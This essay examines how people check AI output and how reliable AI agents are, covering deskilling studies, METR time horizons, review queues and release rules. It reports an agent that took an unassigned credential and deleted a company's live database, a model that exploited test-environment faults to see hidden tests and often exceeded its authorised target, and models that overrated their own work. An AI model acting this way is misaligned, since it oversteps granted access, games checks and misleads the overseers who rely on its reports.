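Someone who relies on a machine for long enough may get worse at doing the work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, since they were not assigned at random.

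A larger Norwegian study found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
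| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI's removal differed significantly from its results before.

Both studies may be right. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also did not find more growths with AI than without it, and may never have depended on it.

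The Polish conditions are closer to those of selective checking. If the Polish result holds up, the people who handle the rejected cases could get worse at them just when hard cases become their whole job.

### The 70% finding

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) estimated that an aid leaves its user worse off than no aid when it is right less than about 70% of the time. Users could ignore such an aid, but *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that people may keep depending on one even when they would do better without it.

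*Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, explains how Wickens and Dixon derived the 70% figure. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability, and the line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

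Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including experiments, and measured the size of each effect, not just its significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 experiments had any result in which the aid did harm. Both came from the same research group, and without them the line would not have crossed zero.

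The percentage also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The software easily passed the 65% mark if they counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored as a correct answer, and fell far short if they counted none of them.

A bank or hospital shouldn't use 70% as a reliability threshold. The experiments measured how well people, often students in a simulator, did a task, not the consequences of their mistakes. A machine that is right 90% of the time exceeds that threshold, but if its checkers miss half of its errors, one item in twenty is still wrong. The threshold can also be too strict. The cheque readers that banks bought in the 1990s needed to read only half of the cheques correctly, because they passed most of the others to people instead of guessing.

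### Rejecting a useful machine

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people could tie their pay either to human forecasts or to those of a statistical model. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

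Later experiments support a narrow version of this finding. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, but these people mostly hadn't seen it fail. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but relied less on the algorithm once they had seen both kinds make errors. The difference disappeared if the algorithm visibly learned from its mistakes.

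People may underuse even a very accurate aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, volunteers made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. They combined the aid's judgements with their own much less efficiently than people working in pairs combined theirs.

What users see of a machine's performance can lead them to rely on it too much or to reject it. Doctors who override nine in ten drug alerts have repeatedly seen those alerts turn out to be wrong. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had seen the supposed AI give ten correct answers in a row. Users may therefore abandon a machine with obvious mistakes for one that makes more mistakes that are harder to notice.

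### When checking too little is rational

Even an unbiased worker may check too little, because the employer bears most of the cost of an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models a worker who can do a task manually, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result.

In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand. Succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Suppose doing the task by hand takes the worker 1 unit of effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile.

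- If the AI gets 65% right, handing over the task saves 1 unit of effort but costs the worker 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units in extra failures. The worker does it by hand.
- If the AI improves to 70%, the extra failures cost the worker only 0.7 units. The worker now hands over every task without checking.

The employer then loses 26 × 0.05 = 1.3 units per task. It saves 0.3 units because in this example it bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort, so the better AI leaves it 1 unit worse off. A small improvement in the AI moves the worker abruptly from doing everything by hand to checking nothing. A worker who is good at spotting errors would check the AI's work, and could leave the employer better off than before.

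The paper also applies the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 17 completely right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. Under the model, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, despite spending about two-thirds as long on each case as when working alone. The example illustrates how to use the model but has too few cases to test it.

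Training can't fix a problem of incentives. In the model, rewarding workers for checks that the employer can observe makes them check more. But an employer who pays for time spent on a page or a click on "approved" may get the time or the click without any real checking.

### When the review queue overflows

Selective checking can also overload reviewers when the number of doubtful cases rises suddenly. Suppose a firm processes 1,000 items a day and sends the least certain 10% to reviewers who can handle 150 a day. If a new type of document doubles the share of doubtful items to 20%, the backlog grows by 50 items a day. The firm must then make people wait, rush the reviewers or accept answers it would previously have rejected.

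Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out how a firm should set its cut-off in these conditions. As the queue grows, the firm should send only riskier items to people, since each new item delays all those behind it. If the machine gets worse, the firm should usually send more. But if keeping errors within a limit requires people to check more items than they can handle on average, any cut-off will either let the queue grow without end or break the limit.

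In one simulation, a content moderation service received ten items a minute, more than its five reviewers could handle. The machine occasionally became less reliable for a few minutes.

| Rule for sending items to people | Severe errors | Average queue | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off | 40.85% | 0.22 items | 58.37 |
| Adjusts to the queue | 4.65% | 5.78 items | 27.00 |
| Adjusts to the queue and the machine's reliability | 2.54% | 6.14 items | 26.05 |

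Most of the improvement came from watching the queue. The fixed cut-off left the reviewers with almost nothing waiting, so it probably sent them too little. A better fixed cut-off might have narrowed the gap. The simulation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers would probably catch fewer errors as the queue grew, so *d* would fall as *p* rose.

### Remedies

An employer can measure *d*, the share of errors that checkers find, by planting known errors in the work and counting how many they find. If they find 140 of 200, *d* is about 70%, give or take 6 percentage points. If the same checkers found 35 real errors that month, the machine probably made about 50, and about 15 got through. The hospital study with the 50 inserted cancers used this method.

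Planting errors can also keep people alert. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove any that checkers miss before those errors take effect.

In a blind second reading, the checker doesn't see the machine's answer, so they can't rely on it. Double keying works this way, as does having two radiologists read a mammogram independently. But the second person does the whole job again, so the check costs *h* instead of *v*.

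A version that takes less work asks people to record a provisional answer before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so the method did not make them better at recognising the AI's errors.

Some failures are invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Only large samples showed how many cases Epic's first sepsis model missed, or that people rather than the machine had probably made most of the errors in the 2000 census.

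Audits, such as the weekly samples in Utah's acne pilot, are slow to measure rare errors. Planting errors shows much sooner how well checkers catch them, but only an audit can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

Checkers can use their time better if the software shows them where to look. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 programmers correcting code from a language model. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the software highlighted the parts that a separate model predicted people would need to edit. Highlighting the parts to which the language model had given a low probability didn't help.

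Highlights can also draw attention away from everything else, as the British screening readers' results on unmarked cancers suggest. Explaining the machine's answer is riskier because, as Sánchez notes, it may increase people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

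## How reliable AI agents are and how their work is checked

The people in those experiments mostly checked one judgement at a time, such as a mammogram rating. An AI agent may search files, run programs and fill in forms for hours before it produces a result, and a mistake at any point can make that result wrong.

### How errors build up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *s*, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *s*ⁿ. The same formula gave the chance of correctly reading a field of *n* characters, but a long task can have far more steps than a field has characters.

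| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, the agent would have to get 99.99% of its steps right.

In real work it is often unclear what counts as a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore measured the length of a task by the time a person would need for it, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. The agent's success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope. If *T*<sub>50</sub> is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

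$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/T_{50}}$$

Setting *S*(*t*) equal to a required success rate *p* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent completes at that rate:

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% success the ratio is about 1/69, and for 99.9% about 1/693. An agent that completes half of ten-hour tasks would therefore complete 99% of tasks that take a person just under nine minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

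### What METR has measured

The standard estimates of an agent's 50% *time horizon*, *T*<sub>50</sub>, come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve for the agent's success rate against the human time. *T*<sub>50</sub> is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can score the results. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can complete, not how long it works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

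METR estimates an 80% horizon as well as a 50% horizon, so its figures can test Ord's ratio. Ord quotes both horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes both for GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
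| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Ord's model | | | 0.32 |

All three agents were less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a ratio of between 0.17 and 0.25.

METR published its newest estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If they succeed at half of 40-hour tasks (a 50% horizon of 40 hours), Ord's model implies an 80% horizon of 13 hours. The ratios between the two horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would put the 80% horizon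 between 3 and 7 hours.

These estimates are rough. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in early March 2026. That month, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

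The choice of curve also exaggerates the gap between the two horizons. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would rise from 0.07 to 0.22, still below 0.32.

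### Why a constant failure rate doesn't fit

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter *k* for how the failure rate changes as a task goes on:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k} \qquad\text{so}\qquad T_p = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here λ sets the overall scale. If *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

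The choice of curve matters most at the success rates that precision-critical work requires. The next table shows GPT-5's horizons at other success rates under each curve, calculated from its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. METR's own curve passes through both of the estimates METR published.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |
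| METR's curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |

At 99% reliability, the longest estimate of an agent's time horizon is 17 times the shortest. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them. To measure them, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A bank that wants to know whether an agent can make payments unchecked therefore has to test the agent on the bank's own payments rather than rely on a time horizon.

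One possible reason for a falling failure rate is that agents repair some of their mistakes. In METR's data, people completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, but that is the figure for 6 hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier errors.

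Agents can be much more reliable on long tasks if they repair their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and at every later step has a 10% chance of finding and fixing each mistake it has already made. Only mistakes near the end are likely to survive, because earlier ones get many chances to be fixed. The agent completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% without repair. It also completes about 90% of 1,000-step tasks, which it would almost always fail without repair.

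This kind of recovery requires some sign that a mistake has happened and a way to undo it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* examined a sample of failed attempts and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. But the newer agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback. A good automatic check can therefore let the agent fix some errors during the work and catch others at the end.

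The curves don't prove that agents recover, though, because some tasks may be easier per minute than others. An agent could have a constant failure rate during every task, but a high rate on half of the tasks and a low rate on the rest. Nearly all the long tasks it completed would then be easy ones, so its failure rate would appear to fall with task length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves METR fits can't rule out even a failure rate that rises during each task.

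*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the failure rate per minute is constant. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI than tasks that took 2 minutes. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that failed 1% of the 2-minute tasks would fail about 14% of the 30-minute ones.

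### Consistency across repeated runs

A 50% success rate doesn't show whether an agent has an even chance on every task or always completes the same half. GPT-5 fell between these extremes in METR's tests. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Other agents show the same tendency. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an estimate that an agent's 50% horizon is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter when it must succeed in four runs out of four instead of in a single run. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task in a single run would then have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 50 minutes four times in a row.

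Consistency is useful to a firm that gives an agent the same kind of task every day. The firm can find out which tasks the agent always completes and use the agent only for those, much as the Canadian weather service used a translation program that handled only weather forecasts. But running a consistent agent again is a less useful check, because the second run is likely to repeat any mistake made in the first.

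Zhao also tested whether a step is equally easy in a short task and a long one. In four experiments, two openly available reasoning models did an artificial task that a program could check step by step. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the instructions seemed to be the largest cause. A firm that measures *s* on short tasks and raises it to the power of *n* may therefore overestimate the agent's success rate on long ones, unless the agent can repair its mistakes.

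### How agents do at real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, but much office work has neither. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* by Hong (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested agents using six recent models on tasks that its own staff had needed to do. People graded the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

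None of the six met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

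Work that scores 82% on average can be useful after editing, but a firm shouldn't send it out unchecked, since every piece fell short somewhere. Epoch is a single employer with demanding research work, so the scores may be higher for routine jobs. But the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark results is a good reason not to choose an agent for a particular job on benchmarks alone.

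METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch's models also ranked their own output above better work by people. An agent with this bias is a poor judge of whether its own work needs review, so a firm that wants to check only some of an agent's work needs confidence scores from another source.

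### Code

Programmers can check code by running it. They write tests that compare a program's behaviour with what it should do, and a computer can run thousands of these in minutes. They also keep every earlier version of the code, so they can usually reverse a bad change. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, checking takes little time and the loss from an error is often small.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the code that the company's staff and agents contributed in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. At that volume, engineers are unlikely to read every line as closely as they once read a colleague's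 work, so automated tests and reviews by other AI models probably do a growing share of the checking.

Tests catch only the errors they were written to catch, and agents sometimes pass them by cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. In some runs the model exploited faults in the test environment to get information about hidden tests or the expected answer. A firm that relies on tests alone could therefore accept code that passes but doesn't work.

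Some firms already let agents change the software their customers use without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), published in the trade publication VentureBeat, reports two surveys of firms that use agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said their firms allowed certain changes based on automated tests alone or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, 56% said so.

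| Firms that use agents, August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 32% |
| Preparing to allow them within 12 months | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 42% |

In July, only 20% had expected to keep human review. Firms rarely change their practices that much in a month, so some of the difference probably comes from who answered. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its readers and panel members, who chose whether to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at firms that use agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of 9 percentage points. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of respondents in August and 44% in July. But the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August sample can't explain the whole change.

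The 32% is the better guide to adoption, because the 56% includes plans. Even the 32% of firms that let agents make changes limit this to specific agents or changes they consider low-risk.

The surveys also suggest why firms keep people involved. Of the respondents whose firms test AI features before release, 61% said that at least one feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. This figure isn't an error rate, because a firm with one failure in thousands of changes counts the same as a firm with dozens of failures.

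### Mathematics

Mathematicians have the strongest check. If a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can verify that each step follows from earlier steps and a small set of basic rules. If any step is invalid, the checker rejects the whole proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what the mathematician intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

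With such a checker, an agent can be useful even if it nearly always fails. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the checker discards the failures at almost no cost. A low success rate only adds to the computing bill, so the agent hardly has to meet any reliability threshold.

Ordinary written proofs don't have this advantage, because an expert may have to do substantial work to verify one. Even for the same task, an agent needs to be much more reliable if its proof isn't in a form that a computer can check.

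### Law, accounts and administration

Most office work has no comparable checker. Some accounting errors show up because the totals don't balance. But if an agent puts an expense in the wrong category or year, the totals may still balance, and catching the error takes someone who knows what the expense was for.

A lawyer can check in a minute whether a court decision exists, but must read it to know whether it supports an argument. Even the quick check only catches errors if someone does it, and lawyers sometimes don't. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The model was primitive by current standards and wasn't acting as an agent, so the case is weak evidence about today's error rates.

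Administrative work can be even harder to check, because the person who receives the answer often can't judge it. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article published by IBM, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, works out what the employee is entitled to, suggests dates and files the request. If it misreads the policy, every later step may be consistent with the error. The employee probably asked because they didn't know the policy, so they may not notice. It may also be unclear whether HR, IT or someone else is responsible for catching the mistake.

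Agents can already do much of the clicking and typing that precision-critical jobs require. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI also demonstrates the model filling in a US income tax return and formatting a legal document. That score would be far too low for unchecked use on a tax return, but the benchmark's tasks are deliberately difficult, so it may understate how well the model handles routine forms.

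Adoption figures don't make clear how much of agents' work is checked. Aquino cites an IBM report in which 55% of organisations were developing or deploying a way of working built around agents, and 60% planned to have agents coordinate work across departments such as finance and personnel. These figures mix plans with regular use, and IBM sells agent systems. They are evidence of strong interest, but they don't show how many payments or leave requests agents now handle without review.

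### Deciding which answers to release

Firms that do this kind of work could still use selective checking if they had a reliable way to pick out the doubtful answers. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a rule that uses a second AI model for this:

1. A model called the generator proposes an answer.
2. Another model, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1 and gives feedback.
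3. If the score reaches a threshold, the organisation releases the answer without human review.
4. If it doesn't, the generator tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. If no answer passes, the task goes to a human expert.

The organisation has to choose the threshold and the number of rounds. With more rounds, more answers pass, but the extra answers may be worse. Suppose the generator always gets a certain question wrong, and the verifier has a 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer. The chance of releasing an error is then 10% after one round and 65% after ten independent rounds. Raising the threshold doesn't always help, because the verifier may give its highest scores to convincing mistakes.

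Cho and Sun therefore have experts test the rule before anyone relies on it. The organisation runs the two models on a set of pilot tasks, with a randomly chosen threshold for each task, and an expert judges the first answer that passes. For each combination of threshold and round limit, this gives the number of answers it would have released, *R*, and the number of those that were wrong, *B*. If the highest acceptable error rate is α, the organisation calculates

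$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(R, \alpha) \le B\big)$$

This is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. A small value is evidence that the combination is safe. The organisation tests many combinations at once, and one might look safe by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test than it would alone. The organisation then chooses the passing combination that releases the most answers.

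The amount of evidence needed depends mainly on the acceptable error rate. If that rate is 5% and there is only one combination of threshold and round limit to test, 59 error-free released answers would be enough for 95% confidence. With ten thresholds and several round limits to test, a combination that uses every round is sure to pass with 125 error-free answers. If the acceptable error rate were 0.1%, the same combination would need about 6,400. A bank that handles millions of similar transactions may be able to collect that many, but a law firm whose cases all differ hardly could.

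Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, allowing at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. As the number of expert judgements grew, the share of questions answered without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17%. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores from the verifier, either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.30% of answers.

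The models' own scores therefore gave some indication of which answers were wrong, but not enough to be trusted without calibration. Even with calibration, more than three-quarters of the questions went to experts. The rule worked much like the cheque readers of the 1990s, but saved less.

The guarantee also has conditions that an office may find hard to meet. Neither model may change after the pilot, so the office has to repeat the pilot whenever a supplier updates a model. New tasks must resemble the pilot tasks, and the experts' judgements must be correct. If the experts miss errors because the text is fluent, the method will accept a rule that lets those errors through.

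### Actions need different checks from text

Cho and Sun's rule works for answers because an answer usually has no effect until someone uses it, but an agent that takes actions can cause damage before it produces an answer to check.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident in an interview with Aquino. Crane had given a routine task to a coding agent from Cursor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a separate test copy of the system. When it found that a login credential didn't match, it deleted a storage volume to fix the problem.

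The agent didn't have a credential for that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. That credential gave full access to the company's storage, including the power to delete. The volume had the same name in the test copy and the live system, and the agent's command deleted the live one. The storage provider didn't ask for confirmation, and the data and its backup were gone in nine seconds. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and records of new sign-ups, and Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later.

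The loss was large because of what the agent could access. The task wasn't precision-critical, and an error in the code would probably have done little damage. A firm can estimate the loss from an error in a document by asking how people will use it, but with an agent it has to consider everything the agent has permission to do and anything else it might gain access to along the way.

The useful checks would have come before the agent acted, because a review at the end would have been too late to save the data. Crane says the project's settings contained explicit safety rules, but these did not prevent the deletion. PocketOS could have given the agent a credential that worked only in the test copy, or kept a backup that the credential couldn't delete. The storage provider could have required a person to confirm the deletion.

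A person can't approve everything an agent does, but can approve the few actions that are irreversible. If an agent takes 200 actions in a task and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approving them all would take 100 minutes, which might be longer than doing the task by hand. If only two of the actions can't be undone, approving those takes one minute. This form of selective checking depends on what an action could do, not on how confident the agent is. The agent can still make and repair mistakes in the rest of the task.

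Newer models may be less likely to go beyond their task. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. As with the error-free cheques, a score of 0% doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

The agent also can't be left to decide which actions need approval. The PocketOS agent may well have mistaken the volume for a disposable test copy, in which case it would have classed the deletion as harmless. The storage system could identify the live volume, so the confirmation step belonged there.

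## How to turn the histories into a forecast

Before a firm lets an agent pay bills without approval, it needs to know what an error costs, what a check costs and how often the agent is wrong. A forecaster can use the same figures to estimate when firms will stop checking.

### A procedure

1. Divide the job into outputs that someone could check separately. An accounts clerk reads an invoice, matches it to an order, assigns it to a budget and pays it, and a mistaken payment usually costs the most. For an agent, list each kind of irreversible action as an output of its own.
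2. For each output, estimate the cost of doing it by hand, of checking it and of an undetected error. Find out how people check the work now, and include any one-off cost of installing the machine.
3. Use the earlier break-even conditions to calculate the reliability threshold for unchecked use, full checking and selective checking.
4. Measure the machine's error rate and coverage on a sample of the real work, and compare them with the thresholds.
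5. Project how quickly the error rate will fall.
6. Add a delay for approval, payment and reorganisation.
7. Give probabilities of adoption by particular dates, and say which observations would change them.

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for a sample of real work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced faults into the agents' tools. Over those two years, accuracy improved greatly but reliability improved only slightly. The models' stated confidence came to match their success rates more closely, but the models got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures only in simulated customer service, not on general tasks such as web research. Selective checking depends on that distinction, so a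 forecaster can't assume that an agent's coverage will rise with its accuracy.

In the customer service test, the agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a bad sign for using them to make payments. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the test's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

The histories give a rough idea of how much delay to add. Mammogram detection software took up to ten years after FDA approval to reach most Medicare screening, and the eye-screening system IDx-DR took almost three years to get a standard billing code. An office tool needs no such approval, so most of its delay comes from connecting it to other software and changing people's jobs.

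### The four histories side by side

| Technology | First use | First use at scale | Usual verification regime | First unchecked use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognition | Mid-1960s, printed addresses | By 1996, US mail | Selective checking | By 2001, raw text for searching archives |
| Machine translation | Mid-1960s, Russian papers at Oak Ridge | 1977, Canadian weather forecasts | Post-editing for publication, no check for gist | Mid-1960s, the same Russian papers |
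| Speech recognition | By the early 1990s, bank calls in Japan | By the early 1990s, the same calls | Selective checking for calls, full checking for dictation | 2021, telephone captions |
| Clinical decision support | 1981, chemotherapy advice at Stanford | By 2008, Medicare mammograms | Full checking by a doctor | Authorised in 2018, diabetic eye screening |

These are the earliest well-documented uses, and there may have been earlier ones. Some dates also depend on definitions. If translating weather forecasts is too narrow to count as use at scale, the date for translation would be decades later, when the free online services appeared.

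Four cases can't establish a statistical pattern. Even if all four technologies shared some feature, as few as 47% of similar technologies might have it, by the same calculation as for error-free cheques. That figure also assumes a random sample, which these four are not.

The seriousness of an error and the user's ability to notice one explain how soon people use a machine's output unchecked better than the age of the technology does, so the procedure starts with those two factors. Scientists at Oak Ridge read raw translations from the start, when the output was at its worst. In clinical decision support, 37 years passed between the first routine use and the first authorised system that acted without a doctor. These dates count against the idea that users check a machine closely at first and relax as it improves. An average of the two gaps would be useless for forecasting agents.

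### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a clerk processes invoices for $6 each and gets 0.5% of them wrong. An AI agent processes them for $0.30 each and gets 8% wrong, but its error rate halves every six months. Checking an invoice costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and fixing an error costs $6. If the firm accepts only the half of the agent's invoices with the highest confidence scores, 0.5% of those are wrong. These figures are invented, and a real firm would have to measure its own.

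For unchecked use, the threshold is

$$p^* = 0.005 + \frac{6.00 - 0.30}{L}$$

where *L* is the loss from an undetected error. If the error rate starts at *p*₀ and halves every *H* months, the agent reaches the threshold after

$$t = H \log_2 \frac{p_0}{p^*}$$

months.

| | *L* = $200 | *L* = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per invoice by hand | $7.00 | $31.00 |
| Unchecked use today | $16.30 | $400.30 |
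| Full checking today | $5.88 | $82.68 |
| Selective checking today | $4.30 | $28.30 |
| Threshold for unchecked use | 3.35% | 0.61% |
| Time to reach it | 7.5 months | 22 months |
| Threshold for full checking | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Time to reach it | Already reached | 9 months |

Selective checking could start as soon as the firm confirms that the accepted half of the agent's invoices is as accurate as the clerk's. Confirming this would take about 600 accepted invoices, or 1,200 in total, even if the test found no errors. At that accuracy, the firm saves $2.70 per invoice whatever an error costs. It would still save a little if it could accept only 6% of the agent's invoices.

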